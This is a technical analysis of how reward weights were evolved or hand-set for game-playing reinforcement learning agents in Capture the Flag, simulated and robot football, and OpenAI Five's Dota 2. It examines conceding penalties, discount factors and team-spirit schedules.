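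The pick-up weight may have fallen because agents needed the reward less as they improved. A beginner may run into a flag by chance, so a reward for pick-ups teaches it the first half of the task. Once an agent reliably carries flags home, the reward for captures is enough to reinforce picking them up. However, mutation also tends to shrink a weight that no longer affects results, so the fall reveals little about whether selection acted against a high pick-up reward or stopped maintaining one.

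The two increases went against this tendency, which makes them better evidence of selection, but luck could still have produced them. If an agent explored new values as often as the rules allowed, it had about 450 opportunities during training, and a given weight changed about 22 times. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a weight with no effect on results would have about a 14% chance of at least doubling, so about two of 13 such weights would do so. With half as many changes, the chance is still about 11%. The calculation is rough because it follows a single line of descent and ignores the copying of weights along with good networks. It also concerns absolute sizes, whereas the published weights are relative, and a weight can double relative to the others partly because the others have shrunk.

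The higher tagging reward may also have suited these agents because they were good at tagging, and so had more to gain from attempting it often. About 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48% for the human players in the study, and they reacted to a newly visible opponent in about 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans.

### The return of home-base defence

To study behaviour, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 1,000 matches for each agent they analysed, cut them into two-second clips and had a program sort the clips into 32 groups. Some groups matched recognisable tactics. Waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear became common early in training. Following a team-mate peaked midway through and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end, which the researchers described as consistent with the larger penalty for conceding.

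In the recorded matches, the agents always played against scripted bots of the same level, so the return of defence reflects a change in the agents' policies and not just in how their opponents were playing. But the agents had trained against a population that was also improving, and agents may learn to guard their base when their usual opponents attack it more effectively. The higher tagging reward could also have led them to defend more, since an agent at its own base meets opponents coming for the flag.

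The link between the penalty and defence is therefore a correlation. Researchers could test it by taking an agent from late in training, restoring its earlier, smaller penalty for conceding, and letting it keep learning. If the penalty was responsible, the agent should defend less than an otherwise identical agent that kept the larger penalty. Jaderberg and colleagues report no such experiment.

### A horizon of seven seconds

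The discount factor was 0.99 for every agent throughout training. A common measure of how far ahead an agent looks is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which here gives 100 steps, or about 6.7 seconds at 15 steps a second. Later rewards still count, but their weight falls quickly. A reward 10 seconds away counts for 22% of its full value, and one 30 seconds away for about 1%.

A match lasts 300 seconds, so the agent learns from a much shorter period than the one that determines who wins. If an opponent has just picked up the flag and needs 15 seconds to carry it home, the coming capture counts as a loss of only 0.10 at that moment with a conceding penalty of 1, and 0.21 with a penalty of 2. Doubling the penalty affects the agent's decision as much as moving the capture 4.6 seconds closer.

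Population-based training could change the reward weights but not the discount factor, so a larger penalty was one of the few ways it could make a distant capture matter more to the agent. As in the optimal reward problem, the best weight depends on the learner, so the doubled penalty may reflect the agents' short foresight more than how much a capture by the opponents harms a team's chances.

### Attack or defend

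The value of a capture also depends on the score, a problem that longer foresight would not solve. Suppose there is time for at most one more capture, and a team can either attack or defend. The table below uses invented chances of scoring and conceding, and $c$ is the penalty for conceding a capture when the team's own capture is worth 1 point. The last three rows count a draw as half a win, as the outer objective does.

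| | Attack | Defend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of scoring | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance of conceding | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Expected internal reward | $0.5 - 0.4c$ | $0.2 - 0.05c$ |
| Expected result when one ahead | 0.80 | 0.975 |
| Expected result when level | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| Expected result when one behind | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The team does better by attacking when it is behind and defending when it is ahead or level, though defending is only slightly better when the match is level. As in the earlier football example, a fixed penalty favours the same choice at every score. Here it favours attacking if $c$ is below about 0.86 and defending if $c$ is above that.

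A penalty of 1 is exactly right only in a level match, where scoring and conceding matter equally. A team that leads by one gains nothing from another capture but loses half a win if it concedes. A team that trails by one gains half a win if it scores and loses nothing more if it concedes.

If the three scores are equally common, a team that always attacks gets an average result of 0.533, one that always defends gets 0.55, and one that makes the better choice at each score gets 0.60. Selection on results would therefore favour penalties above 0.86, which make the team always defend, even though adapting to the score would give better results. Selection would not favour a penalty of 1 over a penalty of 10, because both make the team defend, so in this example we can infer from the size of an evolved penalty only whether it is above or below the threshold.

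The example also shows how a penalty could grow while the designers' objective stays the same. Suppose opponents are weaker early in training, and an attacking team concedes with probability 0.2. Always attacking then gives an average result of 0.60, against 0.55 for always defending, and the threshold moves to 2. A penalty of 0.5 makes the team attack, which is the better of the two fixed choices. When the opponents improve and the chance of conceding returns to 0.4, the same penalty still makes the team attack, although defending is now better, so selection would start to favour larger penalties. But stronger opponents do not always require a larger penalty, since a penalty of 1 would have led to the better fixed choice in both periods.

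An FTW agent's table had one number for each event and no entry for the score or the time left. Its network had a memory and could have kept count of captures, but the internal reward did little to encourage a change of tactics when the agent was ahead or behind. If an agent did change tactics, selection might favour it for a while, but its own learning would tend to remove the habit. Real matches offer more than two choices, and one player can attack while the other defends, so fixed weights may hurt performance less than in the example.

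### What the comparisons isolate

The study compared the full FTW agents with simpler versions. The table also gives the results of a separate test called fetch, in which two copies of an agent collected flags without opponents.

| Agent | Reward | Training partners | Network | Flags per fetch match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake points | Quake defaults | Itself | Standard | 9 |
| PBT with Quake points | Quake defaults | Population | Standard | 14 |
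| FTW without temporal hierarchy | Evolved weights | Population | Standard | 23 |
| Full FTW | Evolved weights | Population | Two timescales | 37 |

The standard network updates at every step. The full FTW agent adds a slower part that updates once every several steps, which helps it use its memory and act consistently over longer periods.

Only the step from 14 flags to 23 isolates the use of evolved rewards, because the two agents compared had the same network and the same kind of population, and PBT tuned the other hyperparameters of both. The step from 9 to 14 combines the effects of more varied partners with those of PBT's tuning and copying. The largest gain, from 23 to 37, came with the new network, but the full FTW population also evolved its own reward weights, which may have differed from those of the simpler version.

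In matches against opponents, the full FTW agents also did much better than agents trained by self-play on Quake points. According to the chart in the blog post by Jaderberg and colleagues, the FTW agents passed the average human's rating after about 100,000 matches and the strong humans' rating after about 180,000. The self-play agents stayed below the strong humans' rating throughout.

Even the comparison that isolates evolved rewards changed two things at once. The evolved scheme adjusted the weights during training, and it also gave non-zero weights to seven events that are worth nothing under the Quake defaults. It penalized five of those events, including conceding. The agents with evolved weights might have done better simply because they were penalized for conceding.

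The study included no hand-set scheme with a penalty for conceding captures. An obvious one would have been the Quake points minus 5 or 6 for each capture by the opponents. Another useful comparison would have kept the signs and random starting sizes but switched off mutation, so that agents could copy weights but not adjust them. A third would have trained new agents from the start on the final evolved weights, as the 2017 study of PBT did with other hyperparameters. Without these comparisons, the results support the claim that evolved rewards work better than Quake's defaults, but not the stronger claim that evolution finds better rewards than a careful designer.

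### Flags without opponents

The fetch test used new indoor maps, and the figures are averages over ten thousand matches. The scripted Quake bots collected 14 flags, about the same as the PBT agents with Quake points. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained some agents on fetch itself, with 1 point for each pick-up and each capture. These agents collected 30 flags with the standard network and 44 with the two-timescale network.

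Nine of the 13 events cannot happen in fetch because they need an opponent. The other four are pick-ups and captures by the agent and its team-mate. The penalty for conceding never applies, so the test cannot show whether it helps a team win. The test may show that training against opponents makes agents worse at fetch. With either network, agents trained on Capture the Flag collected 7 fewer flags than agents trained on fetch. Some of that gap could come from guarding a base that was never under threat, and some from lack of practice at fetch.

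With no opponents in the test, a single capture would have been enough to win, yet the full FTW pair collected 37 flags. This suggests that the agents sought captures for their own sake, as their internal reward encouraged them to do. They may still have been trying to win, since further captures did not put the win at risk and a cautious team might keep going in case opponents appeared. A clearer test would attach a risk to each further capture once the team had a safe lead. A team that cared only about winning should then stop, while one that cared about captures might continue.

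Part of the gain from the two-timescale network seems to come from teamwork. Jaderberg and colleagues found that only agents with this network waited in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. In fetch, one player can then carry the flag home while the other waits to collect it again. The 37 flags average one every 8 seconds, so the average carry took at most 8 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent picking up a flag values a capture 8 seconds later at about 30% of its full reward. Carrying a flag home was therefore within the agents' short horizon, at least when nobody was in the way.

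### Opponents from outside the population

Tests against people give a better idea of how far the selection measure captured what the designers wanted. Forty people with experience of first-person games played matches with and against the agents on maps new to both. Teams of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per match, on average, than teams of two FTW agents. Faster and more accurate tagging explained only part of the agents' advantage, since the agents still won more often when the researchers made them miss as often as humans do. Jaderberg and colleagues report in their post that later agents that saw the game with a delay of 267 milliseconds still beat strong human players in most matches, with the humans winning 21% of the time.

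The researchers also asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses. After six hours of practice, the testers could win consistently on a single complex map that the agents had not trained on. They mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their own captures to avoid them. When the map changed from match to match, as it did in training, the testers won only 25% of matches and drew 6.3%.

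Opponents in the population rarely met the same agent on the same map twice, so an agent lost little by keeping to predictable routes. The selection measure therefore put little pressure on agents to vary their routes, and none of the 13 reward weights could have encouraged variation directly. The testers' success on the fixed map revealed this weakness, which a high rating within the population had not.

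## A conceding penalty that fell and rose in simulated football

The penalty for conceding doubled during training in DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents, but in the company's simulated football it first shrank towards zero and grew only later. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) evolved the reward weights for football teams of two. The game's rules are simple enough that we can work out which penalty matches the aim of winning.

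Each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. It can accelerate, turn and jump, and it kicks by spinning hard enough for an arm to strike the ball. It chooses an action every 0.05 seconds. A match ends when either team scores, or in a draw after 45 seconds. The population had 32 agents, and the program drew four at random for each match, so an agent's team-mate and opponents both changed between matches.

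### Four rewards and mixed inheritance

The internal reward had four parts:

- a reward when the agent's team scores;
- a penalty when it concedes;
- a reward for the player's speed towards the ball;
- a reward for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal.

The last two are dense rewards, meaning that an agent can receive them at almost any step. The reward for approaching the ball carries no penalty for running away from it, so a player can collect it repeatedly by retreating and approaching again, much as the bicycle agent gained reward by riding in circles. The reward for the ball's speed is negative when the ball rolls the wrong way, so without discounting, moving it back and forth earns no net reward.

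Some versions of the agent also had a separate discount factor for each reward. In the report's notation, these agents learned to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{4} w_j \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma_j^{\,t}\, r_{j,t}\right]$$

where $r_{j,t}$ is reward $j$ at step $t$, and $w_j$ and $\gamma_j$ are its weight and discount factor. In the other versions, all four rewards shared one discount factor. PBT adjusted the weights and the discount factors during training.

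Selection relied on Elo ratings. Once an agent had learned from 2 billion steps, the program began comparing it with other agents drawn at random, at most once every 400 million steps. If the agent's expected score was below 0.47, a deficit of about 21 Elo points, it copied the other agent's whole network. For each of its other settings, it kept its own value or took the other agent's with equal probability. Each setting then had a 10% chance of changing, on a scale of 20%.

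This mixing, known as crossover, weakens the link between a reward weight and the network it was paired with. In Capture the Flag, a poor weight could spread because its agent had a good network, whereas in simulated football such a weight had only an even chance of being copied along with the network.

Crossover can also produce a balance of rewards that neither agent had. Suppose one agent gets 2 points for a goal and loses 1 for conceding, while another gets 0.2 and loses 0.1. For both, the penalty is half the goal reward. An agent that takes its goal reward from the first and its penalty from the second gets 2 and loses 0.1, so its penalty is a twentieth of its goal reward. The opposite mixture makes the penalty five times the goal reward.

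### The penalty that matches the result

Since the first goal ends the match, a team wins exactly when it scores and loses exactly when it concedes. Let $W$, $L$ and $D$ be the probabilities of a win, a loss and a draw. The ratings count a draw as half a win, so a team's expected score is

$$S = W + \tfrac{1}{2}D = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(W - L)$$

Suppose that the agent receives $a$ for a goal and loses $c$ for conceding, with no other rewards and no discounting. Its expected reward is $aW - cL$. If $a = c$, this equals $a(2S - 1)$, so a policy that earns more reward also has a better expected score. If $a \neq c$, a policy can earn more reward than another but have a worse expected score. The figures below are invented, and a goal is worth 1 point.

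| | Open play | Cautious play |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of losing | 45% | 20% |
| Chance of a draw | 5% | 40% |
| Expected score | 0.525 | 0.60 |
| Reward with a penalty of 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Reward with no penalty | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Cautious play gets better results, but an agent whose conceding penalty is below 0.4 earns more from open play. The reason is the value that the penalty places on a draw. Compared with losing, a draw saves the agent $c$ points, and a win is worth $a + c$ more. If a loss counts as 0 and a win as 1, a draw therefore counts as

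$$\frac{c}{a + c}$$

When the penalty for conceding equals the reward for scoring, a draw is worth half a win, as in the ratings. When the penalty is half the reward, a draw is worth a third of a win. An agent with no penalty has no reason to prefer a draw to a defeat.

If no match ended in a draw, the penalty would not matter, because lowering the chance of losing would raise the chance of winning by the same amount. How strongly selection acts on the penalty therefore depends on how often the teams fail to score.

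In Capture the Flag, any fixed penalty was imperfect because the score changed during the match. Here, play stops at the first goal, so the teams are always level. Apart from the effects of discounting and the two dense rewards, one fixed ratio is therefore right throughout each match and throughout training.

### How the weights and the play changed

The evolved weights moved away from that ratio. Liu and colleagues report that the penalty for conceding fell towards zero across the population early in training, so that it counted for less than scoring, then rose again towards the end. The weight on running towards the ball quickly lost importance relative to the others. The researchers interpret this to mean that the agents first learned to score and then learned to defend as well.

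The players' behaviour also went through stages. At first they ran at the ball faster and faster, and team-mates crowded around it. Later they ran at it less directly and spent more of the match at least 5 metres apart. Passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over that distance. The overall numbers of passes and interceptions hardly changed.

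The researchers also set up a passing test. One player had the ball, both opponents stood in front of it in the middle of the pitch, and its team-mate was free on the left or the right. The table shows the total passes and interceptions in the first 5 seconds of each of 100 trials, for the same agent at two points in training.

| Steps of training | Team-mate's position | Passes | Interceptions |
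|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Left | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion | Right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion | Left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion | Right | 56 | 27 |

At 5 billion steps, the player tried to dribble past the opponents wherever its team-mate was, so some of the 31 passes on the right may have been accidental. At 80 billion steps, it used its team-mate on both sides, though it still passed more reliably to the left. None of the four rewards was specifically for passing.

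These results are good evidence that teamwork developed, but they provide little information about the conceding penalty. Passing helps a team score, and spreading out makes passing easier, so both could have improved without any change in the penalty. A direct test of defending would have been to give the ball to an opponent and record whether the agents protected their goal. The closest measure in the study is the number of long interceptions, which stayed flat. The agents could still have become better at defending if their opponents' passing improved at the same rate.

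In a more suggestive experiment, the researchers altered one part of what an agent observed, such as the position of the ball or another player, and measured how much its choice of actions changed. The ball had the most influence throughout. The other players' influence grew from about 5 billion steps onwards, but a single opponent had less influence than the team-mate, especially up to 20 billion steps. An agent that learns to attack before it learns to defend might behave this way, but attackers also need to know where their opponents are.

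### A penalty for each stage of learning

A low penalty could have helped beginners, even though equal weights correctly represent the goal of winning. Suppose that taking risks with the ball raises a weak team's chances of scoring and of conceding from 5% to 20% each. With equal weights, the expected reward is zero either way, so the agents have no reason to take risks and get little practice at shooting. Without a penalty, the expected reward rises from 0.05 to 0.20. The extra risk does not lower the team's rating, because its expected score remains one half, and the practice may soon help it win matches.

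Once both teams can shoot, the same openness may lead a team to concede more extra goals than it scores. Agents with a larger penalty for conceding then have an advantage, and selection can restore the penalty. On this account, the weights changed because different weights came to benefit the agents, while the objective stayed the same. This is the optimal reward problem with a learner that improves during the search.

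The account is plausible, but the study did not test it. Liu and colleagues compared agents with and without dense rewards, memory and separate discounts, but never varied the conceding penalty alone. A useful experiment would keep the penalty equal to the goal reward throughout training and let the other settings evolve. If those agents learned to score as quickly as the others, the early fall in the penalty would have been unnecessary.

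### Drift under weak selection

The penalty could also have changed without helping any agent. An agent could be replaced when its expected score was only slightly below one half. The ratings were fairly steady, since one match could move a rating by at most 0.1 points, so a gap of 21 points took hundreds of matches to open. But as in Capture the Flag, a real gap could have come from something other than the reward weights.

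The limits on copying also limited how much mutation could change a weight. An agent had about 45 opportunities to inherit in the first 20 billion steps, so a given weight had mutated at most four or five times on average. If each mutation multiplied the weight by 1.2 or 0.8, even five decreases in a row would have left about a third of its original size. A fall to nearly zero by that point would therefore have come mainly from the spread of agents that had low penalties from the start, or from growth in the other weights. Low penalties may have spread because they helped. In a population of 32, they could also have spread by chance, but high penalties could have done so just as easily.

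The late rise is harder to attribute to chance, because mutation tends to shrink weights. Over the last 40 billion steps, a weight could have mutated about ten times. If increases and decreases were equally likely, it would have had about a 5% chance of at least doubling. But the published measure is relative, so a fall in the other weights would also have made the penalty look larger.

Repeated runs are a better way to tell selection from luck. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues trained three populations from different random starts, using agents without memory. They reasoned that a setting with little effect on performance would evolve less consistently from run to run, because selection would be acting on other settings. Two settings evolved similarly in all three runs: the learning rate of the critic, the network that estimates future reward, and the strength of a bonus for varying actions.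 The researchers drew no such conclusion about the reward weights, so the appendix does not support the claim that the penalty's fall and rise were adaptive.

Even a consistent trend is not conclusive evidence of selection. The critic's learning rate tended to fall, but mutation also pushes a setting that has no effect downward. The comparison with the policy's own learning rate, which the researchers judged to matter less, strengthens the evidence. A similar comparison would help with the reward weights. If the conceding penalty rose late in every run while a dummy weight with no effect on the reward drifted or shrank, selection would be the likely cause.

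Later work gives another reason to suspect that selection on reward weights was weak. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained populations of 16 players with humanlike bodies. Players trained with two additional teamwork rewards, one for kicking towards a team-mate and one for covering more of the pitch, did worse overall than players trained with only the original rewards. In principle, PBT could have removed the harm by shrinking the two new weights. The researchers suggest that PBT tuned the larger set of weights poorly, perhaps because the population was small.

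### Separate discount factors

How much a reward matters depends on both its weight and the discount factor, which determines how far ahead the reward counts. Suppose a player runs towards the ball at 2 metres per second and receives 0.01 points per step for each metre per second. If it kept this up indefinitely, the discounted total would be 2 points with $\gamma = 0.99$, but only 0.2 with $\gamma = 0.9$. Evolution could therefore cut the importance of chasing the ball to a tenth by lowering $\gamma$, without changing the reward's weight.

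The balance between scoring and conceding can shift in the same way. If goals have a discount factor of 0.99 and conceded goals one of 0.995, a goal 10 seconds away counts for 13% of its full value and a conceded goal for 37%. At that distance, a penalty of 0.37 balances a goal reward of 1. Discounting makes almost no difference for events about to happen, so the penalty must then be about 1 to balance the same reward. The two weights alone are therefore not enough to tell how the agent would trade attack against defence.

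As the 2019 agents with separate discount factors trained, their factors for scoring, conceding and moving the ball towards goal rose, so they gave more weight to these rewards further in the future. The factor for running towards the ball fell once the players had learned basic movements. These agents reached a goal difference of 0.2 against a set of test teams after 15 billion steps. Similar agents with a single discount factor took 35 billion steps, but eventually did better against those teams.

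With separate discount factors, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value is no longer guaranteed to improve its policy, according to a footnote in the 2021 study. This is because its preferences can change as an event comes closer. Suppose that a player can either chase the ball for an immediate 1 point, discounted at 0.9, or make a run that leads to 0.8 points a second later, discounted at 0.99. One second before the choice, chasing is worth 0.12 and the run 0.54, so the player prefers the run. When the moment arrives, chasing is worth 1 and the run 0.65, so the player chases the ball and doesn't make the run that the earlier estimate assumed.

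### Did the rewards move closer to the objective?

Liu and colleagues claim that the agents' rewards "automatically align more with the team objective over time". Two of the changes support this, because they brought the internal reward closer to the match result. The weight on running towards the ball fell, which reduced a reward that a player can earn without helping its team. The discount factors for scoring and conceding rose, so goals later in a match counted for more.

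The conceding penalty fits the claim less well. As the penalty shrank, a draw became worth less and less in the agents' reward, but it still counted as half a win in the ratings. In this respect the reward moved away from the objective early in training and came back only towards the end. The claim describes the direction of some of the weights, or perhaps the difference between an early agent and a late one, but not a steady approach to the objective.

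The agents' estimates of future reward also show that the dense rewards remained important. In videos of trained teams, the two dense rewards account for most of the estimated value early in a match, while scoring and conceding account for most of it once one team has a clear advantage. The agents may still have cared more about winning than these estimates suggest. If every available action brings about the same dense reward, that reward adds to the estimate without affecting which action the agent chooses.

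A reward that resembles the objective more closely can also be worse for learning. In the 2021 study, some humanoid players had already learned skills such as dribbling and shooting in separate drills, but then received rewards only for scoring and conceding. They learned to score but could not get up after a fall, and they played very poorly overall. The players with dense rewards did much better on a measure that did not include those rewards.

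The measure of success also had weaknesses. The 2019 study chose its test teams by Nash averaging, which finds a mixture of agents that no other choice can exploit. Adding copies of an agent can change Elo ratings but does not change the result of Nash averaging. The procedure picked three teams that, according to the researchers, beat one another in a circle. One of them ranked only fifth by Elo.

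In a tournament between the study's own teams, agents with memory and separate discount factors had the highest rating, but agents with a single discount factor did better against the three test teams. Liu and colleagues concluded that the training population was less varied than the test teams. A reward that exactly matched success within that population would therefore still have been an imperfect guide to playing football well. Similarly, the late rise in the conceding penalty may have suited the way this population attacked rather than football in general.

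### Scoring and conceding in later football agents

The 2021 humanoid players again had separate, evolved weights and discount factors for scoring and conceding. The designers' objective was now explicitly defined as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Selection used Nash averaging instead of Elo, so an agent gained little from beating many copies of the same weak opponent.

Matches still lasted 45 seconds, but play now restarted after each goal, which made the right penalty harder to specify. With several goals possible in a match, equal weights rewarded goal difference rather than winning. A team that loses two matches 1–0 and wins one 3–0 still has a goal difference of +1. As in Capture the Flag, the best trade-off also depended on the score, which fixed weights cannot take into account.

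In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) set the reward weights by hand for a one-against-one game between small humanoid robots. They trained the agent in simulation in two stages. In the first, one policy learned to score against an untrained opponent, with a weight of 1,000 on scoring and 0 on conceding. In the second, the agent played earlier versions of itself, and both weights were 1,000.

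Like the sequence that evolution produced in 2019, this one puts scoring first and conceding later, but here the designers chose the order. Their choice does not show that an early penalty would have done harm. An untrained opponent rarely threatens to score, so a penalty would seldom have applied in the first stage.

Haarnoja and colleagues gave the robots a kind of defensive test that the 2019 study lacked. When a stationary opponent started with the ball, the trained agent first moved between the ball and its own goal in all ten trials. When the opponent started away from the ball, the agent went straight for the ball. Haarnoja and colleagues attribute the blocking to a task reward that includes keeping the opponent from scoring. They did not report the same test for an agent trained without the penalty for conceding, which might also have learned to block to win the ball and score.

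## Reward weights set and changed by hand in Dota 2

OpenAI's Dota 2 team also set its reward weights by hand, and during training it changed how they applied. Its system, OpenAI Five, played Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. It trained from June 2018 to April 2019 and beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) includes the full reward in an appendix.

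Each player in Dota 2 controls a character called a hero, which collects gold and experience and grows stronger over the match. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the opponents' base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero makes roughly 20,000 decisions in that time. Copies of one network controlled all five heroes on a team. In 80% of training matches the latest version played against itself, and in the rest it played older versions.

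The designers' objective was to maximise the chance of beating professional players. Team members who knew the game wrote the weights once, at the start of the project, based on what players generally consider good.

### The reward table

A team reward goes to all five heroes, while a solo reward goes only to the hero concerned.

| Event | Weight | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Team |
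| Change in the ancient's health, as a share of the maximum | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a tower, tiers 1 to 4 | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Unlocking stronger troops ("megas") | 4 | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Team |
| Death of the team's courier | −2 | Team |
| Death of the hero | −1 | Solo |
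| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | Solo |
| Gold spent, per unit | 0.0006 | Solo |
| Experience gained, per unit | 0.002 | Solo |
| Change in health, as a share of the maximum | 2 | Solo |
| Change in mana, the energy for spells, as a share of the maximum | 0.75 | Solo |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
| Last hit, the killing blow on an enemy soldier | −0.16 | Solo |
| Deny, the killing blow on one's own soldier | 0.15 | Solo |
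| Being in the wrong lane, per second | −0.15 | Solo |

The negative weight on killing an enemy hero looks like a penalty, but a kill also brings gold and experience, which the table rewards separately. Berner and colleagues explain that these rewards are very high and that the −0.6 trims the total. The amounts vary from kill to kill. With round, invented figures of 300 gold and 400 experience, the killer receives

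$$300 \times 0.006 + 400 \times 0.002 - 0.6 = 1.8 + 0.8 - 0.6 = 2.0$$

A kill that brought only 100 gold and no experience would have a net reward of zero, and any additional gold or experience would make it positive. The weight on last hits is also negative because the gold and experience they bring are rewarded separately, and the net reward for a last hit is about 0.4. Evolved weights need to be interpreted with the same care, since the total reward that follows an event also depends on the weights of other events that often happen with it.

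The team modelled the table loosely on potential-based shaping but did not claim its guarantees. The health reward comes closest, because a hero that loses health and recovers it also regains the reward it lost, apart from discounting and the time scaling described below. A given change in health counts for more when the hero has little left. At a fraction $x$ of full health, the formula gives a value of $(x + 1 - (1-x)^4)/2$, so with a weight of 2 a hero loses 0.56 points with the first half of its health and 1.44 with the second. Gold rewards do not cancel in this way, because a hero keeps the reward for gold after it spends or loses the gold.

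### Subtracting the opponents' rewards

The table has no entry for losing a tower, and when an opponent kills a hero, it penalises only the hero that dies. The program supplies the missing penalties by subtracting the opponents' average reward from each hero's own:

$$\rho_i' = \rho_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{opponents}} \rho_j$$

Here $\rho_i$ is hero $i$'s reward from the table. The ten adjusted rewards always sum to zero. When one team destroys a first-tier tower, each of its heroes gains 2.25 points and each opponent loses 2.25. For team events, the penalty for conceding therefore equals the reward for scoring throughout training. This one-to-one ratio was also the one that matched the result in simulated football, where the first goal ended the match.

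OpenAI (2018) said the subtraction was also meant to keep the agents from finding situations where both teams gain. If every hero could collect 400 gold a minute without fighting, each would earn 2.4 points a minute, which would match the reward for a win in a little over two minutes. Since the same network usually played both sides, it could easily have learned such a truce. After the subtraction, two teams that collect gold at the same rate earn no reward for it.

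The adjusted reward still measures a lead in points, and a team can collect more gold than its opponents but lose the game because they destroy its Ancient.

### Team spirit

A second adjustment determines how far heroes share their rewards. The designers called it team spirit, $\tau$, and it blends a hero's own reward with the average for its team, $\bar{\rho}$:

$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

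At $\tau = 0$ each hero receives only its own reward, and at $\tau = 1$ all five receive the team's average. Blending doesn't change the team's total, so the program can subtract the opponents' average before or after blending and get the same result. The table below shows what happens to the 2 points from the kill above, leaving out the victim's penalty for dying.

| Team spirit | Killer | Each team-mate | Each opponent |
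|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 0.3 | 1.52 | 0.12 | −0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.32 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

OpenAI Five's team spirit started at 0.3 and ended at 1. Raising it gave heroes a reason to help their team-mates, much as rewards for others' welfare can in social dilemmas, but it also changed the relative rewards for different events. A first-tier tower is worth 2.25 to every hero at any level of team spirit. A hero that makes a kill gets about 1.5 times as much for the tower as for the kill at $\tau = 0.3$, and more than five times as much at $\tau = 1$. Higher team spirit therefore shifted each hero's incentives from kills and gold towards buildings and the final result, although the weights in the table stayed the same.

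The penalty for an opponent's solo success also rose almost fourfold relative to a hero's reward for its own. At $\tau = 0.3$, an opponent's kill reduces a hero's reward by about a quarter of what the hero gains from its own kill. At $\tau = 1$, the two amounts are equal. Selection may have caused a similar rise in Capture the Flag, but in Dota 2 the rise followed from a schedule that people wrote with teamwork in mind.

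Berner and colleagues say that they ultimately wanted $\tau = 1$, because their goal was the team's success, but that a lower value gave agents a clearer signal early in training. If the heroes' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, sharing them equally ($\tau = 1$) cuts the effect of a hero's own action on its reward to a fifth, but cuts the random variation only to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 45%. The hero then needs about five times as much experience to detect the effect. However, sharing lets it learn about actions that benefit only its team-mates, which it would ignore at $\tau = 0$.

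### Scaling rewards with game time

Heroes become so strong during a match that a single blow late in the game can kill many soldiers at once. Without a correction, most of the reward would come from the final stages and learning would neglect the opening. The program therefore multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by

$$0.6^{\,T/10}$$

where $T$ is the number of minutes since the match began. The factor is 0.6 after 10 minutes, 0.22 after 30 and 0.10 after 45.

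One effect is that winning matters more as the match goes on. A win is worth 2.5 of the kills in the example at the start and about 25 after 45 minutes. Barracks have a larger weight than a win, but they are worth less than one after about four minutes. The fixed tables in Capture the Flag did not allow priorities to change in this way. But the factor depends only on the clock, so it favours the same trade-offs whether a team is ahead or behind.

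The scaling also makes agents give less weight to later events. At any moment in the match, a tower that will fall in 10 minutes counts for 60% as much as one that falls now, before ordinary discounting. The longest horizon that OpenAI Five used was 14 minutes, measured as $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the scaling shortens it to about 8 minutes for everything except the result.

### Changes in mid-training and the evidence for them

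OpenAI Five's engineers chose its reward weights by hand, taking the role of the outer search. They tracked the agent's skill with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, tried changes when improvement levelled off, and kept some and reversed others. Random play scored 0, and a gap of about 8.3 points meant that the stronger agent won 80% of matches. The agent was rated against 83 reference opponents, mostly from OpenAI Five's own history, so the rating had the same weakness as ratings within a population. Matches against professional teams provided an occasional outside check.

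The engineers made only minor tweaks to the event weights when new versions of the game appeared, and they never tuned the health formula. Berner and colleagues say that the original weights worked fairly well, but they give no dates, old values or tests for the tweaks. Good final play is therefore evidence that the weights were adequate, but it doesn't show that they were the best available.

The experiments on team spirit ($\tau$) covered only early training. In small runs that each held $\tau$ constant, agents reached ratings up to about 125 fastest with $\tau = 0$, and ratings of 150 and 175 fastest with $\tau = 0.5$. The hypothesis that later agents would do best with $\tau = 1$ was untested.

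A second full training run, called Rerun, weakens the case for raising team spirit to 1. It used the final versions of the game and the network from the start. The engineers began raising its team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 on day 13, at a rating of 210, and Rerun later won over 98% of matches against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that 0.8 is better than 1, but it shows that an agent can reach this level without full sharing.

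There is better evidence for changing the discount factor. OpenAI Five's horizon grew from 60 seconds to 840 during training. With a 60-second horizon, a win 30 minutes away is worth practically nothing. With an 840-second horizon, it is worth about 12% of its full value, or 0.6 points. When the researchers continued training a skilled agent from a 180-second horizon at several different horizons, the longer ones led to more wins, though the gains shrank at the longest horizons. Here too, Rerun reached OpenAI Five's level without the last increase, from 360 seconds to 840.

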